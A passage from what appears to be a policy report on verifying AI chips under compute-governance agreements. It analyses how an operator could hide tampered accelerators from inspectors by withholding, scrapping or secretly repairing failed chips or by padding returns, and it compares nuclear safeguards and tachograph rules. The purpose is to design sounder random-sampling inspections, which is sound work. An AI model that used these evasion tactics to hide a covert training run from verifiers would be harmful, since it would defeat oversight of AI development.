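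The assumption that mistakes are independent is probably the least realistic. A new employee who doesn't know the rules might return 20 tampered chips in one month, after years in which nobody returned any. If the average number of mistakes stays the same, clustering makes a year with no mistakes more likely. An operator could therefore go undetected for longer than the table suggests, and then give inspectors a lot of evidence at once.

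Finally, the model has the operator reporting all its clean failures and no healthy chips. It has reasons to depart from both.

### Where the missing chips go

The operator's simplest option is to keep dead chips in storage. Fifty GPUs take up little space, and a data center already has shelves of spare and broken parts. The operator could also leave a dead chip in its server and stop sending work there. That looks less suspicious than locking the chip away, but it may waste more hardware. If one dead GPU makes an eight-GPU server unusable, 50 failures could idle up to 400 chips.

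If the operator has a media retention contract that covers GPUs, it can keep the altered chip on site and still get a replacement. It can also scrap the chip, as operators routinely do with old hardware, and no inspector can examine a chip once a recycler has shredded it. Finally, it can have someone outside the supplier's network repair the chip so that it can go back into use.

An operator that withholds a defective chip mainly loses the replacement that the supplier would have provided. According to BNN Bloomberg, NVIDIA's warranty normally lasts three years, and outside China the company usually replaces a defective GPU during that time. After the warranty and any support contract have ended, the operator loses nothing by keeping a broken chip.

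Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) put the cost of 16 H100s at about $500,000, or $31,250 each, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI. At that price, losing 50 a year would cost the operator about $1.6 million, or 0.05% of the value of its whole fleet (about $3.1 billion).

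Chips cost far more where export controls restrict supply. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) reports prices of up to $3.4 million for a server with NVIDIA's newer B300 chips, five to six times the US price. *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown* (James, 2026) reports that even five-year-old A100 servers had tripled in price, to as much as $82,000.

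| What the operator pays for | Cost per chip | Cost for 50 chips |
|---|---|---|
| New H100s at the 2025 price (Scher and colleagues) | $31,250 | $1.6 million |
| B300s at the highest Chinese price (Ferreira), assuming eight per server | $425,000 | $21 million |
| Used A100s at the highest Chinese price (James), assuming eight per server | $10,250 | $510,000 |
| Unofficial repair in China (BNN Bloomberg) | $1,400–2,800 | $70,000–140,000 |

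The server prices include processors, memory and networking, so they overstate the cost of the GPUs. Even the highest figure would probably not stop a government or large company that wanted to hide a major training run. Whatever the price, the loss is 50 chips out of 100,000, or 0.05% of the fleet's value.

The loss matters more to the secret project. If 5% of the remaining tampered chips fail each year and the operator neither repairs nor replaces them, about 774 of the original 1,000 will still work after five years. The operator can tamper with more chips to make up the difference, but each one takes work to alter and then has to be kept away from inspectors.

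### Repair outside the supplier's channel

An operator that can get its tampered chips repaired discreetly avoids most of these losses. The small Chinese companies that already fix restricted NVIDIA chips could make these repairs.

Reuters reporters spoke to two of them, both in Shenzhen, for a 2025 report that BNN Bloomberg republished. The owners of the larger one had repaired gaming GPUs for 15 years before they started on AI chips in late 2024. Their new company, which fixes up to 500 AI chips a month, has a test room with space for 256 servers, where staff can recreate a customer's data center to check that a repair has worked. The other company switched from renting out GPUs to repairing them in 2025. It says it can repair up to 200 a month, and charges about 10% of a GPU's original price.

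Together, these two companies could handle 8,400 chips a year. The hypothetical operator's 50 failed chips that had been tampered with would be about 0.6% of that, or around three days' work for the larger company.

*THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware news outlet Gamers Nexus, describes independent repair shops that salvage working silicon from the dead circuit boards of banned GPUs. Some then modify the hardware by hand to give it more memory than NVIDIA's own products have. One person the reporters met in China thought that removing a GPU from its board and resoldering it was not especially difficult. A verifier may therefore encounter a processor that is still in use after the board that carried its serial-number label has failed.

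But none of this shows that an operator could recover every failed chip. The repair companies reported their own capacity figures, and neither gave a success rate. Adding memory to a graphics card is also much easier than replacing the high-bandwidth memory inside an H100's package. An NVIDIA spokesperson told Reuters that using restricted products without approved support was "a nonstarter, both technically and economically", although the demand for repairs suggests that many Chinese customers disagree.

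Customers use these companies because they have no official alternative, and apparently not to hide tampering. An operator in a country with normal NVIDIA support would attract attention if it shipped broken GPUs to Shenzhen. It would also expose its altered boards to outside technicians, who might recognise the tampering and tell someone. A large operator might prefer to train a few repairers of its own.

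### Why some tampered chips might still get through

To keep tampered chips from being returned, the operator must tell the technicians who remove broken chips which ones to hold back, but anyone it tells could become a whistleblower. If it doesn't tell them, they will send tampered chips to the supplier like any others.

An operator hiding tampered chips could have a trusted employee check every outgoing serial number against a secret list. Suppose that person misses one tampered chip in 100. Inspectors who examine every return would then have a 39% chance of detecting the tampering in one year and a 92% chance over five years. If a second person independently makes the same check, only one tampered chip in 10,000 gets through, and the chance of detection falls to 0.5% in one year and 2.5% over five. Two fairly careful people could therefore withhold more than 999 in 1,000 tampered chips.

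Automation can help either the supplier or the operator. If the operator's software opens support tickets automatically, the supplier may learn about a fault before the trusted employee can stop the report. The operator could turn off automatic tickets for some servers, but it would need a believable reason for excluding them. It could also program the software to filter out the tampered chips, which would be more reliable than using a person but would leave the secret list of those chips on a computer.

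The tampering might also cause failures. Extra wires and reworked solder joints can break, and altered firmware can mishandle faults that the original would have handled. The operator would then have more failed tampered chips to intercept. If tampering doubled the failure rate, 100 tampered chips would fail each year, and the operator could let through only about one in 1,950 to keep the yearly chance of missing any below 5%. Unusual faults might lead technicians who don't know about the tampering to ask the supplier for help.

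Repairs by the supplier's engineers are harder for the operator to control. An engineer who opens a server to replace one GPU can see the others, and may take the whole board away. The operator can avoid this only by not calling an engineer whenever a chip in that server fails.

Withholding whole boards would also be much more expensive, and the cost depends on where the tampered chips are. If every repair replaces an eight-GPU board and chips fail independently at 5% a year, about 34% of boards would have at least one failure in a year.

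| Where the 1,000 tampered chips are | Boards with a tampered chip | Boards to withhold each year | GPUs on those boards | Cost at $31,250 per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight on each board | 125 | 42 | 337 | $10.5 million |
| One on each board | 1,000 | 337 | 2,693 | $84 million |

Most of the GPUs on the withheld boards would still work, so the operator might recover some of their value. It would still have a strong reason to put its tampered chips on the same boards.

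### Too many returns instead of too few

An operator can also hide tampering by reporting healthy chips as broken. Suppose it returns all 50 tampered chips that failed but adds 5,000 healthy, untampered ones. The tampered share of returns drops from 1% to 0.5%, and 300 inspections have a 78% chance of finding a tampered chip instead of 95%. If the operator also withholds 45 of the 50 tampered chips, the chance falls to about 14%.

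Inspectors can counter this by examining a fixed percentage of the returns rather than a fixed number. If they examine 6%, the chance of detection goes back up to 95%, but the operator's extra chips raise the number of inspections from 300 to about 600.

Returning thousands of healthy chips would be difficult if the supplier checked them. NVIDIA asks for test results before it approves a return, and a sudden doubling in the number of chips with no detectable fault would be hard to explain. A small number would be easier to explain, because the operator could claim its fault-prediction software had flagged them.

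The operator may be able to hide the fact that it is withholding tampered chips just by returning others in their place. If it withholds 50 tampered chips, it can send in 50 healthy ones, or clean ones that it has deliberately damaged, so the total number of returns looks normal.

### Would anyone notice the missing failures?

Suppose the operator doesn't make up the difference. The verifier expects 5,000 returns and receives 4,950.

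The number of failures varies by chance from year to year, even if the failure rate stays the same. If chips fail independently, the typical variation (the standard deviation) is about the square root of 5,000, or 71, so chance could easily explain a shortfall of 50. If the verifier accepted false alarms in 5% of years for an honest operator, the alarm would go off when returns fell below about 4,884. The tampering operator would trigger it in only about 17% of years.

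The shortfall becomes easier to detect over time, but very slowly. Over five years, the operator would withhold about 250 chips from an expected 25,000, a shortfall of 1.6 standard deviations. The shortfall would take 18 years to reach three standard deviations, a common threshold for taking a result seriously, and few accelerators will stay in use that long.

Larger-scale tampering should be easier to notice. An operator that had tampered with 10,000 chips and withheld all their failures would return 500 too few chips each year, a shortfall of about seven standard deviations. But this holds only if the verifier knows the normal failure rate exactly. If it knows only that the rate is between 4.5% and 5.5%, it should expect an honest operator to return anywhere from 4,500 to 5,500 chips, even before allowing for chance. The verifier would need to know the rate to within about 0.15 percentage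 points (one standard deviation) for a shortfall of 500 to reach three standard deviations.

Nobody knows the failure rate that precisely. Chinese repairers told Reuters that an NVIDIA GPU generally lasts two to five years before it needs repair, which would mean roughly 20–50% fail each year. Staff on the Delta supercomputer replaced 0.45% of its GPUs a year. The repairers see only broken chips, most of which have run around the clock for years, so their estimate may not apply elsewhere. A verifier couldn't use either figure to tell whether 4,500 returns was suspiciously low.

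Failures can also come in groups. If technicians always replaced eight chips at a time and returned an average of 5,000 a year, the yearly count would have a standard deviation of about 200. A shortfall of 500 would then be only two and a half standard deviations below the average, even if the verifier knew the average exactly.

The verifier may learn more by looking at where failures are missing. Suppose it divides the fleet into 100 groups of 1,000 neighbouring chips, and all the tampered chips are in one group. At a 5% failure rate, it would expect about 50 returns from each group but get none from that one, which would practically never happen by chance. The operator could fill the gap by returning clean chips from elsewhere, but if the verifier had a record of each chip's serial number and position, the operator would first have to move those chips into the group.

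At Delta's rate, the same test would be almost useless. Each group would average four or five replacements a year, and about one honest group in 100 would have none.

Spreading the tampered chips evenly across the fleet would defeat the test even at the higher rate, because each group would be missing only one return every two years. But if suppliers replace whole boards, spreading the chips out also makes withholding so expensive that the operator would have to choose between a visible gap in returns and a large bill. Spreading them out might also slow a secret training run, which works best on chips with fast connections to one another.

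Records of individual chips are better evidence than totals. If each chip regularly sent the "all OK" signal that Petrie and Aarne suggest, the verifier could list the chips that had stopped sending it and ask where each one was. Shavit's scheme relies on a directory of who owns every chip, which someone must update when an operator resells or damages one. Shavit also suggests investigating in the rare case that an operator loses a large number of chips or destroys them beyond recognition. The paper doesn't say how many chips would justify an investigation, and 50 out of 100,000 might not.

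### Treating broken chips as working ones

The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would require states to account for every broken chip individually. It would ban the largest AI training runs worldwide and bring nearly all AI chips into monitored facilities. A broken, defective or surplus chip would count as working until an international technical body had arranged for someone to certify its destruction. States could not destroy chips without supervision, and nobody could salvage or resell their parts without the body's permission.

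A state would also have to give 14 days' notice before transferring any AI chips, even within its own borders. The technical body would have to approve the transfer, and inspectors could watch it. In an emergency, the state could move the chips first and report the transfer as soon as practicable. Each state would keep a register of its chip clusters, with their locations and any available serial numbers, and update it at least every 90 days.

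These rules would block several ways for the operator to keep a chip from being inspected. It could no longer claim to have scrapped a chip without a certificate. Sending a chip to an unofficial repairer would require approval, and stripping it for parts would normally be illegal. Hiding a pile of broken chips could also break the rules, because the treaty requires states to declare any group of chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s. Fifty broken H100s on a shelf would count as 50 working ones, and states may not split up a group to avoid declaring it.

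The rules would also make the storeroom a very good place to inspect. If the operator returned all its clean failures and stored its 50 tampered ones, inspectors would need to examine only one stored chip to find tampering. To avoid this, the operator would have to store clean failures too. Even if it kept all 4,950 of them, 1% of the stored chips would be tampered, so inspecting 300 at random would have a 95% chance of finding one, the same as when the operator reports everything.

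This works only if inspectors can examine the stored chips and know which ones have failed. The draft opens declared facilities to physical inspection, but because it treats broken chips as working ones, it does not clearly require the operator to report failures. The operator could leave a dead tampered chip in its rack, and the register would not change. To find it, inspectors would have to test the chips in the racks or include them in a random draw.

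The draft also sets no deadline for destroying a broken chip, so an operator could keep one indefinitely. It does not require anyone to check the chip for tampering before it is destroyed. An operator could therefore destroy evidence of tampering by shredding an altered chip in front of inspectors, who would then certify the destruction. The draft leaves the details of destruction to an unwritten annex, which could fix this by requiring an examination first.

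The fourteen-day notice period has a similar weakness. It gives inspectors time to arrange a visit, but it also gives the operator time to undo its alterations. Inspectors could seal the chip when they receive the notice, but this would help only if they reached it before the operator had finished undoing them.

The treaty could also give operators a stronger reason not to withhold tampered chips. It would allow limits on how many new AI chips manufacturers make each year, with enough production to replace aging ones. If an operator could get a replacement only by presenting a destruction certificate, it would forgo a working chip for each tampered one it kept, however rich it was. The draft doesn't link replacements to certificates.

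Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not yet exist. They would also give inspectors continuous physical access to the chips at first, which would leave much less need to wait for repairs. A smaller agreement could still adopt the rule on broken chips, because tracking failed hardware requires much less access than monitoring everything the working chips do.

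## How do other inspection systems handle maintenance and operator-chosen samples?

Nuclear inspectors and traffic police also check equipment that its operator may have reasons to misuse, and both sometimes do so while the equipment is already open for maintenance. But neither system lets the operator decide which items inspectors can see.

### Reactors: checking the fuel while the core is open

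IAEA inspections, known as safeguards, aim to detect whether a country is diverting nuclear material from civilian use to weapons. Most power reactors hold their fuel in a closed steel vessel. To replace spent fuel, the operator has to shut the reactor down and open the vessel, usually every year or two. Inspectors can check the fuel then without causing a second shutdown. The IAEA has largely designed its methods around this cycle, according to *Analysis of safeguards verification challenges for long-life Small Modular Reactor cores* by SCK CEN, Belgium's nuclear research centre.

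Between refuellings, inspectors can use seals and cameras to find out whether anyone has opened the vessel or moved fuel. According to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International, such measures allow the IAEA to verify the amount of material less often.

A reactor's operator chooses when to refuel, so it knows when inspectors will come. However, it can't show them only part of the core, because opening the vessel exposes all of the fuel. It also can't put off refuelling forever, because the reactor would eventually stop producing power.

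This approach works less well for some newer reactor designs. Several small reactors under development would run for ten years or more without refuelling, so inspectors would lose their regular access to the fuel. Sealing spare accelerators inside a rack, as Petrie and Aarne suggest, would create the same problem for repair-based inspection.

Some reactors, including Canada's, refuel a little at a time while they are running, so inspectors have no single moment when they can see everything. This is closer to how chips leave a data center. The IAEA has investigated inspecting these reactors at random times with little warning, according to *Short Notice Random Inspections*.

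### Fuel plants: declare first, learn about the inspection later

Inspectors face a similar difficulty at plants that make reactor fuel. Uranium cylinders arrive and finished fuel assemblies leave throughout the year, so inspectors who come on fixed dates can miss many of them. Fixed dates also give the operator time to prepare for each visit.

Part of the solution came from plants that enrich uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope uranium-235. In 1983, after more than two years of talks, the countries with centrifuge technology agreed to let inspectors into the centrifuge halls within two hours of a request, sometimes with no earlier announcement. A year later, two researchers at Brookhaven National Laboratory in the United States proposed combining random visits with a "mailbox", as Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006) recount in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice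 Random Inspections*. Some fuel plants have since used mailbox declarations. The method has four steps:

1. Each day, the operator enters what it has received, produced and prepared for shipping into the mailbox, which is typically a tamper-resistant computer. It does not know whether an inspection will follow.
2. The operator keeps each item on site for an agreed time.
3. Inspectors arrive at random times, with little or no notice, and read the declarations.
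4. They choose some of the items and check them against the declarations. They can weigh a cylinder, measure its gamma rays without opening it, or take a sample for a laboratory.

The operator has to submit its declarations before it knows which days inspectors will pick. If it regularly makes false declarations, it risks having one checked, so inspectors can also use their results to infer something about the days they weren't there.

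The holding time matters because inspectors can check only items that are still on site. Boyer and colleagues calculated four combinations of visits and holding times that would meet the IAEA's detection goal. Their figures are for a medium-sized enrichment plant, not a fuel plant, but the trade-off is the same:

| Random inspections a year | Holding time | Inspections × holding time |
|---|---|---|
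| 6 | 32 days | 192 days |
| 10 | 20 days | 200 days |
| 14 | 14 days | 196 days |
| 18 | 11 days | 198 days |

The product is always close to 200 days, so if the visits are far enough apart, inspectors can reach slightly more than half of the cylinders that pass through the plant in a year. With fewer visits, the operator has to store its cylinders for longer. The IAEA would not want to make too many visits, and Boyer and colleagues doubted that operators would tolerate the longest holds, so they suggested 10 to 14 visits a year as a compromise. The arrangement at the time involved 12 scheduled visits and a holding time of about 30 days.

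For low-enriched uranium, the IAEA aims for a 50% chance of detecting, within a year, the diversion of an amount containing 75 kg of uranium-235. Most of the calculations for the invented operator use 95% instead. If 1% of the operator's chips had been tampered with, inspectors would need a random sample of 69 chips for a 50% chance of detection, compared with 299 for 95%. If the tampering continued and inspectors drew a new sample of 69 each year, their chance of finding it would reach 97% after five years. A verifier that mainly wants to deter tampering might find the lower yearly chance acceptable.

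### What a mailbox can't catch

Random checks of a mailbox can expose a false declaration but not an item that the operator never declared. An operator that keeps tampered chips out of the repair flow exploits the same gap.

Nuclear inspectors have some protection because uranium that enters a plant must either leave or still be there. If the operator removes some without declaring it, the accounts should no longer balance. This doesn't help if the operator secretly brings in extra uranium, enriches it and takes it away, because that material was never in the accounts. Boyer and colleagues wrote in 2006 that inspectors were visiting enrichment plants up to 17–21 times a year without being able to detect this.

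One proposal was for inspectors to make random visits to the stations where cylinders connect to the centrifuges. They would compare the cylinders there with those declared in the mailbox, and any undeclared cylinder would be evidence of a violation. Cameras would start recording when the inspectors announced themselves, so that the operator couldn't quietly disconnect a cylinder before they reached it.

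In this example, undeclared cylinders are present on 19 of the 351 days in a year when the operator might risk using them, so one random visit has a 5.4% chance of falling on a day when they are present. The calculation is the same as for drawing tampered chips at random, with 5.4% in place of the tampered share. Thirteen visits give a little over a 50% chance of detection, and 54 visits give a 95% chance.

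### Tachographs: sealed devices and approved workshops

European Union law limits how long truck and bus drivers can work without a break. A tachograph in the vehicle records driving time, speed and distance. Like a chip that logs its own use, the tachograph belongs to a company that could profit from making it record false data.

The current tachograph rules are in the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 165/2014*, as amended in 2024. The rules on driving times and tachographs have also covered vans over 2.5 tonnes on international journeys since 1 July 2026, according to the European Labour Authority.

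Only workshops, fitters and vehicle manufacturers that a national authority has approved may install or repair a tachograph. After checking that it works, they seal it with their own registered mark. They also seal connections that someone could tamper with, such as the one between the motion sensor and the gearbox.

Other people may break a seal only if they are trained inspectors carrying out a check or mechanics whose repair to the vehicle requires it. If a mechanic breaks the seal, a written statement of the time and reason must stay in the vehicle. An approved fitter or workshop must check and recalibrate the tachograph, then replace the seal, within seven days. The tachograph also records its own repairs and which workshop did them. These rules are much stricter than any that appear to exist for accelerators.

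An approved workshop must also inspect every tachograph at least every two years. It checks that the seals are intact and looks for manipulation devices or signs that someone has used one. The truck company can choose the date within the two-year limit, but not which of its vehicles to bring in.

If a tachograph breaks, the company must have an approved workshop repair it as soon as circumstances permit. If the truck can't return to base within a week, the company must have it repaired on the way. Until it is repaired, the driver must keep records by hand. National authorities must have the power to ban a truck from the road if its owner ignores these rules, as far as national law allows.

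Trucks are also checked at the roadside, where the company doesn't control which truck is chosen or when. Officers can send a suspicious vehicle to a workshop for tests and keep any manipulation device as evidence. Newer tachographs can also send data to officers by radio while the truck is moving, including the latest attempted security breach and the longest interruption to the power supply. The regulation doesn't allow automatic fines based on this data, but officers can use it to decide which trucks to stop. They can still stop others at random.

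### How drivers and workshops cheated

The best evidence on workshop fraud is old. The European Commission's *Impact Assessment on measures enhancing the effectiveness and efficiency of the tachograph* (2011) gives an estimate that around 30% of workshops servicing the older, analogue tachographs had been involved in fraud. Authorities tried to exclude those involved in fraud when they chose workshops for digital tachographs, which became compulsory in new vehicles in 2006, but European police and inspection organisations still questioned whether the approved workshops were trustworthy.

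Some transport companies owned the workshops that inspected their trucks, a problem that seemed particularly serious in Germany. After approval, an independent workshop could also develop a close business relationship with a customer. Companies that repair accelerators for an operator would have the same conflict of interest.

Audits of the workshops rarely uncovered this kind of fraud. The Netherlands had a more effective method, in which the authorities chose tachograph calibrations at random for a second check. Just after the workshop had finished, the nearest available inspector asked it to repeat the calibration and then compared the results. A workshop that had just helped a customer cheat would have had little time to hide it.

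The seals were unreliable too. Europe had no common standard for them, some were fragile or easy to forge, and anyone could buy fakes online. Some people put seals on newer devices that didn't need them, because poorly informed officers might fine the driver if a seal was missing.

Some drivers and companies also cheated by using magnets or electronic devices to alter the signal from the motion sensor. These were hard to see at the roadside because the sensors were difficult to reach, but a workshop could find them. In France, officers who stopped a truck at night had to wait until the next day for a workshop to examine it. If they didn't immobilise the truck, the driver could remove the evidence overnight. An operator with 10 days to ship a failed chip would have a similar opportunity to remove evidence of tampering.

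The 2014 regulation addressed several of these problems. National authorities must now take measures to prevent conflicts of interest between workshops and transport companies. They must also audit each workshop's procedures at least every two years and carry out unannounced technical audits of at least 10% of workshops each year. There seems to be no public estimate of how much workshop fraud remains, so it is hard to tell how well the changes have worked.

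### What roadside checks find

Officers found around 300,000 offences involving tachographs in nine million roadside checks in 2007 and 2008, or about one for every 30 checks. Many of these, such as driving with another person's card, did not involve altered hardware. The European Commission warned against applying the rate to all trucks, because officers may have stopped the ones that looked suspicious, which helps catch offenders but makes it harder to estimate how many there are.

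The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2024) covers 2021 and 2022, when officers checked about 3.56 million vehicles at the roadside. If roughly six million vehicles have tachographs, as they did at the end of 2010, an average vehicle would go more than three years between roadside checks. Across all checks, including those at company premises, officers recorded about three million offences, 12% of which involved recording equipment. That category includes devices that were only faulty, so it doesn't measure tampering.

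Tachograph tampering continues. European traffic police found 537 manipulated digital tachographs during one operation, according to the trade news site Trans.info. In November 2026, after a roadside inspection, Spanish police arrested two drivers on suspicion of falsifying records (The Leader, *Two drivers arrested over tampered tachograph on AP-7 near Cartagena*, 2026).

The checks depend on having enough people and equipment. EU law requires each country to check at least 3% of drivers' working days, but six countries missed this target in 2021–2022. Between 2019–2020 and 2021–2022, the number of officers trained in digital tachograph records fell from 20,058 to 17,081, and the number of devices for analysing the records fell from 13,031 to 8,336.

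### Why chip repairs are different

| Inspection | Who chooses the item | Who chooses the time | What discourages withholding | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor refuelling | Nobody needs to, because the whole core is open | The operator, within limits | The reactor needs new fuel to keep running | Some new reactors would rarely refuel |
| Mailbox inspection | Inspectors, from the operator's declarations | Inspectors | Material accounts and cameras | Items that never enter the accounts |
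| Tachograph workshop | Nobody, because every vehicle must go | The truck company, within two years | Officers can examine the truck on the road | Dishonest workshops |
| Roadside check | Officers | Officers | Trucks have to use public roads | Hidden devices and limited staff |
| Chip repair | The operator | The operator, once a chip has failed | Mainly the loss of a free replacement | Tampered chips that nobody reports |

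Reactors refuel on a schedule, so inspectors would notice a missed refuelling. Chips fail one at a time, and the verifier usually learns about a failure only if the operator reports it. If no report arrives, the chip may still be working.

Accounting doesn't solve this problem either. A verifier with a complete register can work out how many chips an operator should have, much as the IAEA can with uranium, but it can't work out how many should have failed.

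The tachograph rules work partly because a truck has to leave its owner's property to be useful. If its tachograph is broken or altered, an officer may stop it on any journey. But an accelerator can spend its whole working life in a building its operator controls, and a tampered one that never fails would never be sent for repair.

A verifier could avoid relying on failures by copying the two-year workshop inspection, but this would be expensive. The invented operator would have to present 50,000 of its 100,000 chips each year, ten times as many as it removes for repair even in the favourable case. At Shavit's rate of 1,000 chips per inspector, this one operator would need 50 inspectors.

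## How could random selection be added to the repair flow?

An operator can make the inspection of returned chips almost useless by keeping its tampered chips out of the repair flow, so the verifier needs some control over which chips it sees. It could choose at random among the chips the operator returns, or take an extra working chip from any server that a technician opens for repair. It could also draw serial numbers from the operator's whole inventory and have repair crews collect those chips, or split its inspections between these draws and returned chips.

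Suppose inspectors examine 300 chips a year and the hypothetical operator has tampered with 1% of its fleet. The operator either reports all its failures honestly or avoids every repair that might expose a tampered chip.

| Where the 300 chips come from | Chance of detection, honest fault reports | Chance of detection, operator avoids risky repairs |
|---|---|---|
| Returned chips, chosen at random | 95% | 0% |
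| Working chips from servers opened for repair | 95% | 0%, but the operator must leave servers unrepaired |
| The whole inventory | 95% | 95% |
| 250 returned chips and 50 from the whole inventory | 95% | 39% |

### Choosing among the returned chips

The simplest change is to choose at random which returned chips inspectors examine. The operator would send the verifier a list of the chips it has declared faulty, perhaps every week, and a random process would pick about 6% of them. The supplier would set those chips aside for inspection, and the rest would go through the usual repair process.

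Random selection costs almost nothing beyond the inspections. The operator can't tell which returns inspectors will examine, so it can't clean up only those. An inspector or supplier who wants to help the operator can't steer the inspection towards clean chips. If 300 randomly chosen returns are all clean, the verifier can be 95% confident that less than 1% of the returned chips have been tampered with.

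But a random choice from a biased group is still biased, and the verifier learns nothing about the chips that the operator never returned.

The same limit applies to digital audits. *Verifiable Random Sampling of Private Data Without a Trusted Single Party* (Karamuk, Glinka and Wolff, 2026) describes a way for a company to prove that it did not cherry-pick a sample of its private data. The guarantee covers only the items on the list the company submitted, so someone else has to establish that the list is complete.

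### Taking an extra chip from an opened server

Alternatively, whenever the operator reports a fault, a random process could pick a working chip in the same server. The technician would remove it along with the failed chip and fit two replacements. For 300 inspections a year, the verifier would need an extra chip from only about one repair in 17.

This makes evasion harder because a tampered chip can reach inspectors when a clean chip in the same server fails, so the operator has to avoid repairs to any server that contains a tampered chip. Servers with more chips are more likely to need repair. If each chip has a chance f of failing in a year, and failures are independent, the chance that at least one of a server's N chips fails that year is 1 − (1 − f)ᴺ.

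| Equipment | Chips (N) | Chance of at least one failure in a year, f = 5% | Same, f = 0.45% (Delta's rate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute tray | 4 | 19% | 1.8% |
| Server | 8 | 34% | 3.5% |
| Rack | 72 | 97.5% | 28% |

The operator would probably keep its 1,000 tampered chips together, in 125 eight-chip servers or 14 racks. At a 5% failure rate, about 42 of the servers or nearly all of the racks would have a failure within a year.

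If an operator never opens its tampered equipment for repair, the computing power it loses depends on whether the equipment can keep working with a dead chip inside. If one dead chip makes an eight-chip server useless, about 29% of the tampered servers would still be running after three years. A rack that can work around dead chips would lose three or four of its 72 chips each year, and 86% of the chips would still work after three years. For such a rack, the 97.5% figure measures how often the operator has to choose between a repair and a dead chip, and greatly overstates how much computing power the operator loses.

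Parts other than GPUs also break. NVIDIA's 72-GPU rack has nine switch trays, which connect the GPUs, and power shelves for the whole rack. An operator can tolerate a few dead GPUs more easily than a failed switch or power supply, so the verifier should be able to take a chip after any repair, even one that doesn't involve a GPU.

The two sides would also have to agree on what counts as opening a rack. Technicians usually pull out one tray of four GPUs and leave the other 17 trays alone. If only that tray counts, the yearly chance that a GPU failure exposes a given chip's tray falls to 19%, lower than for an eight-chip server. Newer designs give operators more reason to argue for the narrow definition. NVIDIA says that operators of its Vera Rubin racks can remove switch trays and diagnose GPUs while the rack keeps running, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential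 computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. The verifier would do better with a rule that any repair makes all 72 chips eligible for selection.

The main weakness is that the operator can open a server without telling anyone. It could replace the dead chip from its own stock and report nothing, or swap the tampered chips for clean ones just before it reports the fault. Numbered seals on the servers would make this riskier, but someone would have to check the seals on servers that the operator never reports, which would mean sending inspectors into the data center anyway. If chips fail as rarely as they did on Delta, only four or five of the 125 tampered servers would have a failure each year, so the operator could abandon those servers.

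### Drawing from the whole inventory

The verifier can avoid depending on fault reports by drawing serial numbers at random from a list of all 100,000 chips, whether working, broken or in storage. Technicians would collect each selected chip at its server's next repair, or by a deadline if no repair came first.

The basic sampling rule then holds no matter how the operator handles its failures, so 299 draws again give a 95% chance of picking at least one tampered chip, or 2,995 draws if the tampered share is 0.1%. These figures assume the same chip can be drawn twice. If each chip can be drawn only once, about 2,950 draws give the same chance at the 0.1% level.

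Without the deadline, the operator could keep a drawn chip from ever reaching an inspector by leaving its server unrepaired or repairing it secretly. Even an honest operator would take a long time to deliver the chips. At a 5% annual failure rate, an eight-chip server has a 29% chance of going three years without a GPU failure. At Delta's rate, the chance is 90%.

A longer deadline lets ordinary GPU repairs bring in more of the chips, again assuming that 5% of chips fail each year:

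| Deadline | Of 299 drawn chips, number collected at an ordinary repair (8-chip servers) | Same, if any repair opens a 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|
| 48 hours | 1 | 6 |
| 30 days | 10 | 78 |
| 90 days | 29 | 179 |
| One year | 101 | 292 |

Technicians would have to make a special visit for the rest. But a longer deadline also gives an operator that knows which chips were drawn more time to remove evidence of tampering. Since 299 special removals a year would take up only a tiny fraction of the operator's computing time, there is little reason to wait for a repair. The deadline of 24 to 48 hours that Avellar and Grunewald suggest would work better here than 90 days.

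Even a 24-hour deadline gives the operator enough time to restore a chip's original firmware. The verifier could prevent this by keeping the list of drawn chips secret and naming each one only when an inspector is next to the server. This would also make a longer deadline safer, because the operator wouldn't know which chips to clean up. However, inspectors or an outside technician whom both sides trust would have to enter the building.

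Several operators might also share the tampering. Shavit points out that a government could make several companies each contribute a few chips to a forbidden training run, so that an audit of any one company would find little. Suppose ten operators with 100,000 chips each have tampered with 100 chips apiece. With 299 draws at only one operator, the verifier would have a 26% chance of finding a tampered chip. With 299 draws at each of the ten, its chance would be 95%, so splitting up the tampering helps the operators only if the verifier doesn't check them all.

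### Mixing returns with fleet-wide draws

Returned chips are convenient to inspect, so a verifier might want to use them for most of its inspections and add a few draws from the whole fleet. Let r be the number of fleet-wide draws and m the number of returned chips that inspectors examine. As before, p is the tampered share of the whole fleet. The tampered share of the returned chips is q, which the operator can reduce to zero by withholding tampered chips.

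The verifier misses the tampering only if every chip it examines is clean. For the fleet-wide draws, the chance of this is (1 − p)ʳ. For the returns, it is (1 − q)ᵐ. If the two selections are independent, the chance that both groups are entirely clean is the product of these numbers. The chance of finding at least one tampered chip is therefore

P = 1 − (1 − p)ʳ(1 − q)ᵐ

With r = 50, m = 250 and p = 1%, q is also 1% and P is 95% if the operator reports all its failures. If it withholds every failed tampered chip, q is zero, so the 250 returned chips add nothing to P, which falls to 39%.

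| Fleet-wide draws (r) | Returned chips (m) | P if operator reports all failures | P if it withholds 90% of failed tampered chips | P if it withholds all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 300 | 95% | 26% | 0% |
| 50 | 250 | 95% | 53% | 39% |
| 100 | 200 | 95% | 70% | 63% |
| 200 | 100 | 95% | 88% | 87% |
| 300 | 0 | 95% | 95% | 95% |

The verifier can guarantee only the figures in the last column, which depend entirely on r. To guarantee a 95% chance of detection, the verifier needs 299 fleet-wide draws, however many returned chips it also examines.

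Election auditors sometimes examine ballots chosen for a particular reason, but according to *Bayesian Tabulation Audits* (2018), those ballots don't count towards the statistical audit unless they are also selected at random. A verifier should likewise keep separate totals for chips selected at random and chips inspected only for other reasons.

Returned chips are still worth examining, if only because the operator may let a tampered one through by mistake. Inspectors can also concentrate on returns that look suspicious, which they must not do with the random draws. A US federal control quoted in the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) already allows this mix of random and targeted inspection, since it has organizations inspect equipment for tampering at random, at fixed intervals, when they see signs of a problem, or in any combination of these.

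### Spares, crews and transport

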